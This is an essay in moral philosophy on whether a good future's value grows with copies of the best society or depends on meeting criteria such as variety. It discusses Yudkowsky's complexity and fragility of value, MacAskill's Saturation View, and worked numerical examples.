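# Complex Human Values and the Number of Copies: Whether a Good Future Is a Quantity to Maximise or a Set of Criteria to Meet

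## What the claim says and what it leaves open

An open problem in axiology, the part of moral philosophy that ranks possible worlds from better to worse, is how much value repetition adds. If a flourishing society like the best version of Earth is good, two of them may be twice as good, slightly better, or no better at all. The answer matters a great deal to a civilisation with a very large stock of matter and energy. Such a civilisation could copy the best society it knows how to build wherever there is material. Or it could keep a few societies going, make sure they have everything people care about, and leave the rest of the material alone.

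People who favour meeting a set of criteria over maximising a quantity often cite the complexity of human values, but this is a weaker reason than it looks. People want happiness, but also freedom, variety, friendship, discovery and some continuity with the past, and a plan to produce as much as possible of one thing seems to miss this. However, this complexity concerns what goes into a good society, and it leaves open how much the thousandth copy of that society adds.

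### Complexity and fragility

*Complexity of value*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, defines the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million repetitions of the digit 7 have low complexity, since one line of code prints them all. A million digits from dice rolls almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves would print them. According to the thesis, human values are like the dice rolls in that no short rule can sum them up.

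Most of the support comes from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, among them consciousness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fair distribution, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. A sceptic will try to shorten the list by treating some items as means to others, for example by arguing that people want freedom only because it makes them happy. In *Complexity of value*, a longer statement of the thesis written with the design of AI systems in mind, Yudkowsky replies that such reductions hold only for small changes. Someone who cared only about happiness would sometimes give people a little more freedom, because it would make them a little happier. With unlimited power, the same person would fill the world with brains in a state of maximum happiness and no freedom. Anyone who thinks that outcome leaves something out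 values freedom for its own sake.

Yudkowsky adds a counting argument. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of 1,000 bytes have any description as short as 990 bytes, so he argues that we should expect attempts to reduce all value to a single principle to fail, as he thinks Bentham's reduction to pleasure did. Taken alone, this argument is weak, because it treats human values as a string picked at random, and many things that look unruly have turned out to have short descriptions. Yudkowsky himself grants that factual reasoning has a simple core, in Occam's razor and the updating of beliefs on evidence. He also concedes that nobody can establish the thesis for certain without first settling what moral claims are about. The list is better evidence, but it is evidence about what people want. LessWrong Wiki acknowledges that one can consistently hold that only some of what people want matters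 morally, and that this part is simple. A hedonist, for example, can accept the whole account of human psychology and still hold that only pleasure and pain count.

Fragility is the thesis that leaving out even a small part of what people value can lose most of the value. The wiki compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to a friend. The usual argument for fragility uses the example of people replaying a single optimal experience for ever. Yudkowsky counts fragility as one component of complexity, but values can have either property without the other. If fifty unrelated goods each contribute 2% of a world's value, whatever happens to the others, no short rule covers them all, yet losing one removes only 2% of the value. If value is simply happiness multiplied by freedom, a world without freedom is worth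 nothing, however happy its people are, even though the rule is short. Fragility therefore depends on how the criteria combine, which a list of criteria does not specify.

### One instance and many

An instance is one occurrence of a valued thing, such as an experience, a life, a society or a planet. What makes an instance good is a separate question from how the value of a world depends on the number of instances in it. Arguments from complexity tend to conflate the two.

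A panel of judges could spend a century scoring possible planets against every item on Frankena's list, using a manual a million pages long, and still value a world by multiplying the best planet's score by the number of planets. However complex the manual, the best plan under this simple rule is to copy the top-scoring planet until the material runs out. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) reach the same conclusion from theory in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future. Where value is proportional to resources, some arrangement of matter must yield the most value per unit, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, but they allow that it might equally be a whole planet with a history that spans epochs.

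Complex values can also lead to a repetitive future by another route. Take a person with fifty unrelated values. One planet each is enough to satisfy forty-nine of them completely, while the fiftieth gains the same amount from every further planet. If the values simply add up, and each of the forty-nine is worth its planet, then out of 1,000 planets 951 go to the fiftieth value. The person's values are as complex as ever, and 95% of the universe serves one of them. (If the fiftieth value multiplies the others instead of adding to them, the person has to keep all fifty going together, and the result changes.)

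The argument from "human values are complex" to "do not maximise copies" therefore needs a further premise about aggregation, meaning how the value of the parts makes up the value of the whole.

### What "twice as good" means

A value function is a rule that gives each possible world a number for how good it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to give these numbers a meaning, so that "twice as good" is a precise claim. They set human extinction, with no worthwhile successor, at zero. One future is then more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first future and extinction is better than the second for certain.

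This definition turns claims about number into claims about risk. Anyone who holds that 1,000 good planets are exactly twice as good as 500 must be indifferent between a guaranteed 500 and a coin toss that yields either 1,000 or nothing. Many people would refuse the toss. If they still refuse after reflection, then by their values the second 500 planets add less than the first 500 did. The definition does not treat their refusal as a separate preference for safety that could be subtracted to find their "real" values.

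The method requires the standard axioms of expected utility theory, including that any two prospects can be compared. Some moral views do not fit these axioms, such as those on which some worlds are neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as others. The method does not require consequentialism, because a person can rank every outcome in this way and still deny that one should always bring about the best.

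### Four ways to value a thousand planets

A civilisation has 1,000 empty planets and two designs for a society. Design A scores 10 per planet and design B scores 9, and each score reflects everything that makes a society good, however complex. Should the civilisation build 1,000 of A, or 500 of each?

If value is a sum over instances, A everywhere is the better choice, with 10,000 points against 9,500, because each planet of B scores one point less than a planet of A. The best-known view of this kind is the total view, on which a world's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it.

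Value may instead be a sum of criteria that saturate, so that each addition to a criterion counts for less the more of it there already is. Suppose the criteria are "society of type A" and "society of type B", and a design whose scores total x contributes 100x/(x + 100). The contribution rises quickly at first but never reaches 100. The first planet of A adds 9.1 points and the five-hundredth adds 0.004. A thousand planets of A come to 99.0, while 500 of each type come to 195.9. Even 21 planets, eleven of A and ten of B, come to 99.7, more than the thousand copies of A. The gambles change too, because a chance at 1,000 planets of A would have to be above 99% to justify giving up a sure 500. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper by MacAskill, applies a curve of the same shape to groups of similar experiences.

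Which option ranks higher depends on how soon value saturates. With a million in place of both hundreds in the formula, the totals are 9,901 for A everywhere and 9,455 for the mix, so A everywhere ranks higher, as it does under the sum. Knowing that value saturates is therefore of very little use without knowing at what scale.

Criteria can also be combined by multiplying them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A very low score on one factor would then make the total value low, and a world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal. In the planets example, the value could be the average score multiplied by the share of the two designs that exist anywhere. Putting A on every planet then scores 10 × ½ = 5, and the mix scores 9.5 × 1 = 9.5. A future with just one planet of each design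 also scores 9.5, because neither factor depends on the number of planets.

The last form is a list of threshold criteria. A world either meets them or fails, and exceeding them adds no value. Suppose the list is "at least one society of each design, and none in misery". Two planets, one of each design, are enough to meet it. The other 998 add nothing, except perhaps as spares in case a society dies out, and each is one more place where misery could arise. A thousand copies of A fail because the other design is missing.

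| Form of the value function | 1,000 of A | 500 of each | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over planets | 10,000 | 9,500 | 19 |
| Sum of saturating criteria | 99.0 | 195.9 | 17.3 |
| Average score × share of designs present | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Threshold list | fails | meets it | meets it |

Only comparisons along a row mean anything, since each function has its own scale.

Whether a value function favours copying is a separate matter from whether it favours expansion, although the table may suggest that the sum favours both and the alternatives oppose both. If the number of planets is added to the product as a third factor, A everywhere gets 5,000, the mix gets 9,500, and twice as many planets bring twice the value. A civilisation with that value function would reject a monoculture, a future that consists almost wholly of identical copies, but would still want every planet within reach.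 Other value functions favour copying but give less and less value to each further planet. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe "variable value" views, which in their simplest version multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. If the scores measure welfare and every planet has the same population, A everywhere still beats the mix on such a view, because the two futures have equal populations and the average is 10 instead of 9.5.

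Products, ceilings and thresholds bear on the number of copies only when they apply to the world as a whole. If a civilisation scores each planet by multiplying happiness by freedom and then adds up the scores, the result is still a sum. Sufficientarians hold that what matters is that people have enough. Tarsney and Thomas class this view as additive, because it converts each person's welfare into a contribution and takes the value of the world to be the total of the contributions. A threshold of this kind does not by itself give a reason to stop at some number of people.

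### Separability and scale

Unlike the other forms in the table, sums are separable, which means that whatever is the same in two options makes no difference to which is better. In Tarsney and Thomas's notation, with X, Y and Z as populations, X + Z is better than Y + Z exactly when X is better than Y. On the sum, one more planet of A adds 10 points and one more of B adds 9, whatever else exists. On the saturating criteria, A is the better choice for the first planet, by 9.1 points to 8.3. Once 500 planets of A exist, another A adds 0.004 points and a first B still adds 8.3, so B becomes the better choice because of planets that are the same in both options.

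Critics find it odd that the lives of the ancient Egyptians, or of aliens in a distant galaxy, should bear on which society to create next. Forethought accepts this implication and argues that anyone who values variety must accept it too, because variety depends on how the things in a world relate to one another. Separability avoids the implication by making such unaffected lives irrelevant to the choice, but it greatly narrows the range of possible views. By a theorem of Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, which the same draft cites, separability and some standard technical axioms together leave only critical-level views. These add up the amount by which each life's wellbeing exceeds a fixed level, and the total view is the case where that level is zero. Much of the dispute over copies is about whether separability or the value of variety is more believable.

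On a linear view of how value grows with resources, twice the resources, equally well used, yield twice the value. On a bounded view, value has a ceiling that it cannot exceed, however great the resources. The resources at stake are those of the affectable universe, the part of the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach or influence. Ord (2021) uses the term in *The Edges of Our Universe*, a study of the causal limits on what spacefaring civilisations could achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the affectable universe at about 20 billion galaxies. They add, in line with the arithmetic of the thousand planets, that if the ceiling is so high that even the resources of 20 billion galaxies would bring value nowhere near it, a bounded view is approximately linear for every choice humanity could actually face.

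## One perfect hour, or one perfect planet, repeated

The best-known argument against filling the future with copies is about boredom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and wrote many of LessWrong's early essays, made it in January 2009. In *Value is Fragile* he imagines a mind with every human value except the desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind finds the best experience it can have and uses everything within its reach to replay it until the end of time. *In Praise of Boredom* describes an alien civilisation that lacks the human kind of boredom. Every alien plays the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, perhaps while unconscious machines look for a better one.

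Yudkowsky expects readers to find a future of one repeated hour nearly worthless, even if that hour is better than any a human has lived. He concludes that a future missing just one of many human values can lose almost all its worth. The argument is persuasive about a repeated hour but much weaker against copies of a whole planet with a long history.

### Why a mind might never get bored

The argument starts from the account in *Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) of why people have so many separate values. Natural selection favours only what leaves more copies of a gene. An animal could in principle aim at this directly, eating and mating only to have descendants, but early brains could not plan that way. The animals that left the most descendants had brains that rewarded immediate things that tended to go with reproduction, such as sweet and fatty food, sex, status, strong alliances,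 helping siblings and finding out important truths. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get these rewards, because adding foresight to an existing brain takes far fewer changes than rebuilding it around a single goal. The rewards still drive people when they do nothing for reproduction, as when people have sex with contraception, eat chocolate or listen to recorded Bach.

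On this account, the taste for novelty is one more such reward. Animals that sometimes tried new things did better than those that never did. An ideal planner would also explore, but only while it expected to gain more than it gave up. Suppose a mind has found an experience worth 100 points an hour, has a billion hours left, and gets no points for novelty itself. It gives up 100 points for each hour it spends searching. If the search has a 1% chance of finding an experience worth 101, the expected gain is 0.01 × 1 × 1,000,000,000, or 10 million points, so the mind should search. Once it has made the easy finds and the chance has dropped to one in a trillion, the expected gain is a thousandth of a point, so it should stop searching and replay its best experience for the rest of its billion hours.

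Human boredom works differently, because people want a steady supply of new things for its own sake. According to Yudkowsky, people do not want to tire of breathing or the laws of physics, which are too basic to vary, or of thinking, which is general enough to allow endless different thoughts. They want novelty at the level in between, where there is something new to learn. Changing the colour of a few pixels in the same game does not provide it.

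He gives other examples besides boredom. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or love, but not real discoveries or real lovers, could spend for ever just having those feelings. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He claims that more than one value would be this damaging to leave out, but not that every value would be.

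Even if all intelligent agents have to explore, they need not all feel boredom. Yudkowsky took his case to AI researchers in a 2011 conference paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. Under a LessWrong post announcing the conference papers, one reader objected that efficient optimisers do show boredom when most of the space they are searching is unexplored. Another asked whether this was like saying that they feel hunger if they have to eat to live. The analogy is a good one, because an agent that explores because it is useful will stop when it is no longer useful and start repeating itself.

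Others expect a very intelligent mind to notice that replaying one hour is a mistake and to correct its own values. To do so, it would need a standard by which the replay is a mistake. Here that standard is the human one, which the mind lacks.

### How much one missing value costs

In the boredom example, a mind that keeps the rest of Frankena's list would have reasons to leave the loop even if it did not value novelty for its own sake. It would still value knowledge and adventure, and it cannot learn the same thing twice unless it forgets in between. It would stay only if the best experience outweighed everything else it cares about, no matter how many times it had already had that experience. This is an assumption about how values add up, and it does not follow from the absence of boredom.

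Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, argued in 2010 that complex values need not produce complex outcomes. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus an overriding wish to fill the universe with orgasmium, a term for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Until the alien has the power to do this, it behaves much like anyone else. Once it does, the outcome is simple, even though the alien's values are more complex than a human's. In the milder case of the person with fifty values, 951 of the 1,000 planets went to a single value. Simple values can also produce complex outcomes. An agent that wanted only paperclips would have to master mining, spaceflight and much else, so its universe could be intricate and still contain nothing people care about.

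In 2019 Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, asked how complex and how fragile human values are. People already differ in what they value, yet few would expect a future shaped by a thoughtful stranger to be worth nothing. Yudkowsky's essays suggest different answers. In *Value is Fragile* he argues that a worthwhile future requires "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals. In *In Praise of Boredom* he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and suggests that people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just those. If three broad traits are enough for a civilisation worth befriending, most other human values can vary a good deal. The danger would then lie in losing one of the few criteria that multiply the value of the rest.

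People differ a good deal in how easily repetition bores them. One reader of the essay replied that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. Another contrasted players who enjoy thousands of rounds of Mario Kart with those who need each new Final Fantasy game, and asked whether the first group should have to give up resources for the second group's more demanding fun.

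In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tied fragility to strong optimisation. Two friends who differ only in how much they care about novelty will usually agree on a holiday, because only a few trips are on offer and the good ones suit them both. If each could choose among all possible arrangements of matter, each would pick an extreme that fitted their own values exactly, and their choices might have little in common. The same applies to any two people, as well as to a person and a machine. To that extent, fragility comes from maximising a single value function without limit, and a small difference in values is harmless when nobody does so.

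The language models of 2025 and 2026 can explain why people would not want to relive one hour for ever, although nobody wrote them a definition of boredom. It is therefore less plausible than it was in 2009 that a machine would lack a human value because nobody had managed to describe it. But a system may still fail to act on a value it can describe, or misapply it in unfamiliar cases. As the LessWrong Wiki points out, many of the terms on Frankena's list seem to have no simple definition that separates valuable instances from worthless ones, so someone who applies them well in daily life may go wrong in a very different setting. Copied planets are such a setting, and people who have thought about them disagree, so a model that had learned human concepts perfectly would have learned that disagreement too.

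### From an hour to a planet

In the perfect-hour case, if the mind forgets each hour before the next one starts, it never feels any monotony, and the aliens enjoy their game as much the millionth time as the first. The objection therefore has to be about what a life or the universe contains, rather than about anyone being bored.

Suppose first that it is about lives, so that a good life must include learning, change and new experiences. A life that consists of one repeated hour fails this test. So does a life that lasts a single blissful hour, which is too short for a friendship to deepen or for one discovery to lead to another. Larger units avoid this problem. An eighty-year life has room for novelty and friendship, a society has room for freedom and fair distribution, and a planet with ten thousand years of history has room for sciences and traditions that no single generation could complete.

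A second planet could be identical to the first, down to the last conversation, and permanently out of contact with it. Its people would not be bored, and they would have real friends. When they discovered something, no one they could ever hear from would have discovered it before. If avoiding boredom is a requirement on each life, it rules out repeating the hour but gives no reason against repeating the planet.

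The objection could instead be that a universe is worse for containing the same thing twice, even if nobody inside it notices. That assumes variety across lives is good in itself, a claim that goes beyond boredom and needs its own defence. The scale at which we judge sameness also needs defending. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes aliens who count more things as the same than we do, and who might look at one day in one human's life and never bother with the rest of humanity. Our civilisation would already be repetitive to them. People who find a thousand varied cities interesting and a thousand identical planets dull are also judging sameness at a particular scale.

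### Why linear value repeats the best unit

On a linear view, repeating one perfect planet is permissible and may even be the best use of everything there is. Moorhouse and MacAskill hold that linear views, and only linear views, are separable in resources at large enough scales. This means that one can divide the future into parcels of matter and time, each of which contributes to the total value independently of the others. The parcels may have to be large, so that each can contain everything that makes a society good.

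Let *R* be the total stock of resources, and let *r* be the highest ratio of value to resources used that any arrangement of a parcel can achieve. No parcel can contribute more than *r* times its own resources, and the values of the parcels add up, so no future can be worth more than *r* × *R*. A civilisation that repeats the arrangement with ratio *r* until its resources run out reaches that limit, apart from any leftover too small for another copy. Using any parcel for an arrangement with a lower ratio brings the total below the limit.

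The best future consists of copies of whichever unit yields the most value per tonne, whatever its size. If a computer running a brief experience of bliss yields 3 points per tonne and a planet with a long and varied history yields 5, the best future consists of planets, but if the computer yields 6, it consists of computers. Complex values can make the best unit larger. If a unit's value is its happiness multiplied by its freedom, friendship and discovery, a tiny computer that produces only pleasure scores zero, and the best unit must be large enough to hold a society.

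The derivation depends on three assumptions. An arrangement must have the same value wherever it is, so a planet is not worth more for being the original Earth. There must be a highest ratio, and there is none if designers can keep finding slightly better arrangements forever. The unit must also be small compared with the total. If planets that exchange art and ideas make one another better, the right unit may be a cluster of planets or a galaxy. If every addition to a civilisation enriched all the rest, however large it grew, no part of it could be valued separately, and the best future would be a single civilisation with no copies in it.

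If two very different planets had exactly the same ratio of value to resources, any mixture of them would be as good as copies of one. If the second-best planet came within 1% of the best, giving it half the resources would lose only half of 1% of the value. On a linear view, variety therefore loses much value in practice only if the best arrangement is far better than the others.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases lie far above the rest, as with wealth or the sizes of cities. Part of their evidence is about experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they suspect him of exaggerating. In a survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences, more than half rated the most intense at least twice as high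 as the other.

This is decent evidence that peak moments differ greatly, but weak evidence that planets do. A planet's score combines billions of lives over thousands of years, and combining many different things usually brings totals closer together. Two well-designed planets might therefore differ by far less than two moments of ecstasy do. The exception is a planet designed for peak moments at the expense of everything else. The more a planet's score depends on its peaks, the more its case resembles that of the perfect hour.

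### The proof from Pareto and Anonymity

Forethought's draft on saturation also derives the result of identical lives, but from two principles common to almost all prominent views in population ethics, without relying on resources or linear value.

Under the Pareto principle, one world is better than another if both contain the same lives, every life goes at least as well in the first, and at least one goes better. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of lives at each level of wellbeing.

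A world called Variety contains three very different people: a botanist at wellbeing 10, a sailor at 9 and a composer at 8. By Pareto, this world would be better if the sailor and the composer were raised to 10. A third world, Homogeneity, contains three exact copies of the botanist, each at 10. By Anonymity, it is exactly as good as the improved world, because both have three lives at 10. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. The same proof works for three billion people, provided that some life in the varied world is less good than the best one.

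The middle step, raising the sailor to 10, might be impossible with the resources available. The proof still holds, because Pareto and Anonymity apply to all possible worlds and the improved world is needed only as a link in the comparison. An average view satisfies both principles, so it also ranks the copies higher, even though it is neither linear in resources nor separable. But the proof compares worlds of equal size, so it gives no reason to create more lives. A reason to copy as widely as possible must come from elsewhere, such as linear value.

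The proof also seems to go further than the derivation from resources, since it ends with copies of one person instead of copies of one planet. How far it goes in practice depends on what makes the botanist's life so good. If her wellbeing comes partly from real friends who are unlike her, a civilisation cannot copy her life without also creating the friends, some of whom may be worse off than she is. The closest it could come is many copies of her whole society. If convincing imitations of friends would do just as well, it could fill the universe with copies of her. Yudkowsky describes a world of that sort, in which a mind enjoys the feeling of love without any real lover.

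Anyone who still prefers Variety has to reject one of the steps, and Anonymity is the one to examine. Someone who values variety can accept the improved world, because the three people keep their characters, interests and histories and simply fare better. But the comparison with Homogeneity relies on Anonymity, under which matching wellbeing levels are enough to make two worlds equally good. Forethought replaces Anonymity with a restricted version, which also requires the worlds to match in the kinds of lives or experiences that have those levels. Three botanists do not match a botanist, a sailor and a composer, so the restricted version does not apply and the proof fails. Someone who looks only at wellbeing cannot restrict Anonymity this way, and can at most claim that the two worlds are incomparable.

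### What separability implies about copies

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proved that anyone who accepts separability and their other axioms must hold a critical-level view. If the critical level is 2, a life at wellbeing 10 adds 8 points. An exact copy adds another 8, and so does the billionth copy, because a life's contribution depends only on its own wellbeing.

Separability leads to sums roughly as follows. If the lives common to two options can never affect which option is better, the value of adding a person cannot depend on who else exists. Each life must then contribute a fixed amount, and the natural way to combine fixed amounts is to add them. The full theorem requires more than this, but the same reasoning applies to copies. A copy can add less value than the original only if the original's existence affects how much the copy adds, and separability rules that out.

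A ceiling on the grand total affects which gambles are worth taking, but the world with the largest sum still ranks first. To favour variety, the ceiling has to apply to each kind of life or society separately.

Anyone who thinks copies add less and less must therefore give up separability, but giving it up is not enough to get that result. The average view is not separable, and it still ranks three botanists above the botanist, the sailor and the composer.

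### The total utilitarian's case for the copies

Some people accept all of this without regret. In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, one utilitarian saw no reason for a civilisation not to collapse itself into orgasmium, at least once it had done what it could to prevent suffering elsewhere. The best case for that attitude is that the repetition makes nobody's life worse. The botanist on the thousandth planet loves her work and her friends as much as the botanist on the first, and it is hard to explain to her why her happiness should count for less because of someone she will never meet. Only an imaginary observer who sees all the planets at once could notice the monotony.

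Views that discount repetition also have awkward results when people need help. Forethought admits that if whole lives are the unit, its saturation view would favour people with very unusual lives over people with common ones, even when the people with common lives are worse off and would gain more. MacAskill takes this as a major reason to make experiences the unit instead. A total utilitarian, who counts every instance in full, can reply that the problem also arises for experiences, because if suffering saturates too, easing a very common kind of pain counts for less than easing an equally bad rare one. This reply is weaker if saturation sets in only at astronomical numbers, as MacAskill proposes, since nothing on Earth would come near them. It is stronger in a universe of copied planets, where a common pain could occur an astronomical number of times.

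The total utilitarian can also try to explain away the preference for variety. Variety has usually been useful because different people and cultures discover different things, and attempts to enforce uniformity have usually made people worse off. Uncertainty about what is good is another reason to try many things. A mind that learned from such cases would dislike a uniform universe whether or not uniformity was bad in itself. Forethought answers that Homogeneity still seems worse even after allowing for this. That answer carries some weight, although people may not be able to set aside a lifelong habit of thought when told that it does not apply.

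Yudkowsky's account of evolution offers a deeper version of the same explanation. If people enjoy novelty because exploration helped their ancestors, a civilisation that had finished exploring might have no further use for novelty. *Utopic Nightmares*, an essay replying to Yudkowsky's writing on boredom, suggests that once better technology no longer does much to improve human life, people could edit boredom out or choose when to feel it. Yudkowsky's answer in *Thou Art Godshatter* is that every human value has such a history, including the love of music and of one's children, and that an origin in natural selection discredits none of them. This is a strong reply to anyone who singles out novelty, but it works less well against a total utilitarian who has an independent argument for adding up wellbeing, such as separability, and uses the evolutionary story only to explain why the conclusion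 feels wrong.

Finally, variety may greatly reduce total wellbeing. Suppose the best arrangement of matter yields twice as much wellbeing per tonne as the next best. A civilisation that divides its resources equally between the two gets 75% of the wellbeing it could have had. To a total utilitarian, that is as bad as leaving five billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies empty. But for whole planets, the gap between the best and second-best arrangements might be tiny, in which case the total utilitarian would lose very little by agreeing to a varied future.

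The unit a total utilitarian would choose to copy depends on their theory of wellbeing. On an objective list theory, knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty are good for people apart from the pleasure they bring, so the best unit may well be a large and varied society. For a hedonist, a planet's oceans, libraries and ten thousand years of history use up matter that could have produced more pleasure directly, unless the best experiences require them. A hedonist should therefore expect the best unit to be closer to the perfect hour than to the perfect planet.

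## A world of varied lives against a world of identical ones

A total utilitarian can accept a universe of copies, but many other people think it would leave out something important. MacAskill has tried to express that view as a value function. He tests it by comparing Variety and Homogeneity, now with enormous populations. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, hardly any two people are alike, and the best life is only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

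The standard theories rank Homogeneity first, as the proof from Pareto and Anonymity showed, and Homogeneity is also the more equal world. MacAskill still thinks Variety is better. In Forethought's draft, he argues for that judgement and builds a theory around it called the Saturation View, which he is developing with the philosopher Christian Tarsney.

### Why variety might be good in itself

Suppose a civilisation could create a moment of love or insight so wonderful that anyone alive today would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. The civilisation never creates that moment, because a slightly better one takes the same resources, and it uses all its resources to repeat the better one. MacAskill feels that this is a tremendous loss, even though every moment in that world is better than the missing one.

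People who share his reaction may prefer variety only because they are used to it being useful, as the total utilitarian suspects. MacAskill therefore asks what they would want within a single life. Someone with an extremely long life could fill it with many different wonderful experiences, or repeat the best one forever without getting bored. He expects most people to choose the variety. The philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare proposed judging a world by imagining having to live through every life in it. In Homogeneity, that would mean living the same life over and over, so anyone who wants variety within a life has some reason to want it across lives.

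A reader of Forethought's replies to critics suggests a different test. You choose between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of whether you have had either before. The reader would choose the better one. The test is right to exclude memory, because nobody in Homogeneity remembers being anybody else. People seem to want a varied life partly to build up memories, skills and a story, and billions of separate lives do not build these up for any one person. The argument from single lives therefore supports variety across lives less than it first appears to.

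MacAskill also points to goods that seem to be worth most the first time they exist. Replicas of Michelangelo's *David* have some value, but each adds less than the original did, and the first person to reach the South Pole achieved more than the thousandth. The same might be true of lives and experiences. But a replica of the *David* obviously differs from the original because Michelangelo did not carve it. It is less clear what an exact copy of a person lacks, since she has made her own friends and done her own work.

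Finally, he argues that a theory that gives weight to variety can avoid several of the total view's worst implications, though whether it does depends on its details.

### Plenitude and a thousand copies of Virgil

The idea that a world is better for containing many kinds of thing is much older than population ethics. Forethought acknowledges in its replies that Plato, Plotinus and Aquinas all discussed it, largely because they wondered why God would create so many kinds of being. The historian Arthur Lovejoy, who traced the idea through Western philosophy, called it the principle of plenitude.

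Leibniz believed that God had made the best possible world, so he had to explain why it contains anything other than the best kind of creature. He answered that multiplying a single thing is a kind of poverty as well as excess. Midas, he wrote, was poorer once he had only gold, and nobody sensible would fill a library with a thousand fine copies of Virgil or eat nothing but partridge.

Leibniz's example of a library full of copies of Virgil supports the case for variety less than it seems to, because the library has one owner. A second copy is useless to someone who already has one, but a thousand towns could each use their own. People on copied planets are more like the towns. Leibniz also used the argument to defend the presence of vice, claiming that a world with only virtue would contain less good overall. So an appeal to variety can justify too much if nothing limits which varieties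 are worth having.

G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities, from 1903, offers a more general basis. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. A varied world could therefore be better than the sum of its lives, but we cannot work out from the principle which wholes gain value or how much. Plenitude also leaves open how much variety is worth. A God with unlimited power can create both another excellent life and a new kind of life that is slightly worse, but a civilisation with finite resources has to choose between them, so it needs a way to decide how much wellbeing to give up for variety.

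### How the Saturation View values a world

The Saturation View sets a rate of exchange by placing every possible kind of experience in a space of types, with similar types close together. An experience's type depends on its qualities, such as whether it is awe or cosiness, how complex it is, and whether it builds or fades. Wellbeing is not part of the type, so two experiences of the same type can differ in how good they are.

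MacAskill pictures this space as a colour wheel with lamps above it. Each good experience sends current to the lamp over its own type and to those nearby. Each colour brightens quickly at first, then more and more slowly, approaching a limit it never reaches. The value of a world is the total light it produces, minus a similar total for bad experiences.

In symbols, let experience *i* have type *tᵢ* and wellbeing *uᵢ*. The intensity of good experience at a point *s* in the space is

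*I*⁺(*s*) = Σ *f*(*uᵢ*) · *κ*( *d*(*tᵢ*, *s*) / *R*(*uᵢ*) ),

where the sum covers every experience with positive wellbeing. Here *d* is the distance between two types, and *R* is the reach, the distance over which an experience with that much wellbeing has any effect. The function *κ* equals 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 at the edge of its reach. In the simplest version, *f*(*u*) is just *u*. A matching formula gives *I*⁻, the intensity of bad experience. The value of the world is then

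*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*).

The saturation function *φ* turns intensity into light. It rises from 0 towards 1 and is concave, so each equal addition of intensity produces no more light than the one before. The cap *C*(*s*) is the value available at *s* when that point is fully lit, and *μ* measures the size of each region. The caps add up to a finite total, which no world's value can exceed.

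Two further conditions turn this framework into the Saturation View. The first limits reach, so that a monoculture of any one type, however many copies it contains, always falls short of the ceiling on value by at least a fixed amount. The second, low-welfare confinement, requires worlds that contain only barely good experiences to have a lower ceiling than worlds that contain better ones.

MacAskill still thinks that a second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the first, and that a near-copy adds about as much as an exact one. He considered basing his view on a theory of identity that counts exactly identical experiences as one. But on that theory, an ideal future could consist of countless lives that differ only in trivial details, such as the shade of an object in the background, and he wanted to rule that future out.

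### A model with nine kinds of experience

MacAskill's simplified version replaces the space of types with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are for kinds of experience that are clearly good or clearly bad, and the centre cell is for experiences with wellbeing between −0.01 and 0.01. An outer experience divides its wellbeing equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally, so a type in a corner contributes to four cells and a type in the middle of a side contributes to six. A centre experience affects only its own cell. The saturation function is *x*/(*x* + 1), and the value of the world is the sum over the nine cells.

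In one example world, a corner type has two experiences, at wellbeing 3 and 5, which together put 8 ÷ 4 = 2 units of intensity into each of four cells. A single experience at 6, of a type next to that corner, puts 1 unit into each of six cells, including those four. Four cells now have an intensity of 3 and produce 0.75 each, and two have an intensity of 1 and produce 0.5 each, for a total of 4. A bad experience at −4 in another corner puts 1 unit of negative intensity into each of four cells, which subtracts 2 and leaves the world with a value of 2.

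Each cell can produce only less than 1. In Homogeneity every experience has the same type. A type in the middle of a side reaches six cells, so the world stays below 6. A corner type reaches four, so the world would stay below 4. Variety spreads its wellbeing over all eight outer types, so it reaches all nine cells and can approach 9. The table compares the two worlds at equal total wellbeing.

| Total wellbeing | Homogeneity | Variety |
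|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.71 | 1.85 |
| 24 | 4.80 | 6.38 |
| 240 | 5.85 | 8.64 |
| 2,400 | 5.99 | 8.96 |

Variety matters little in the smallest worlds. If the copied experiences were 20% better, Homogeneity would rise to 1.95 in the first row and exceed Variety. By the second row, no improvement to them would be enough, because Variety is already above 6.

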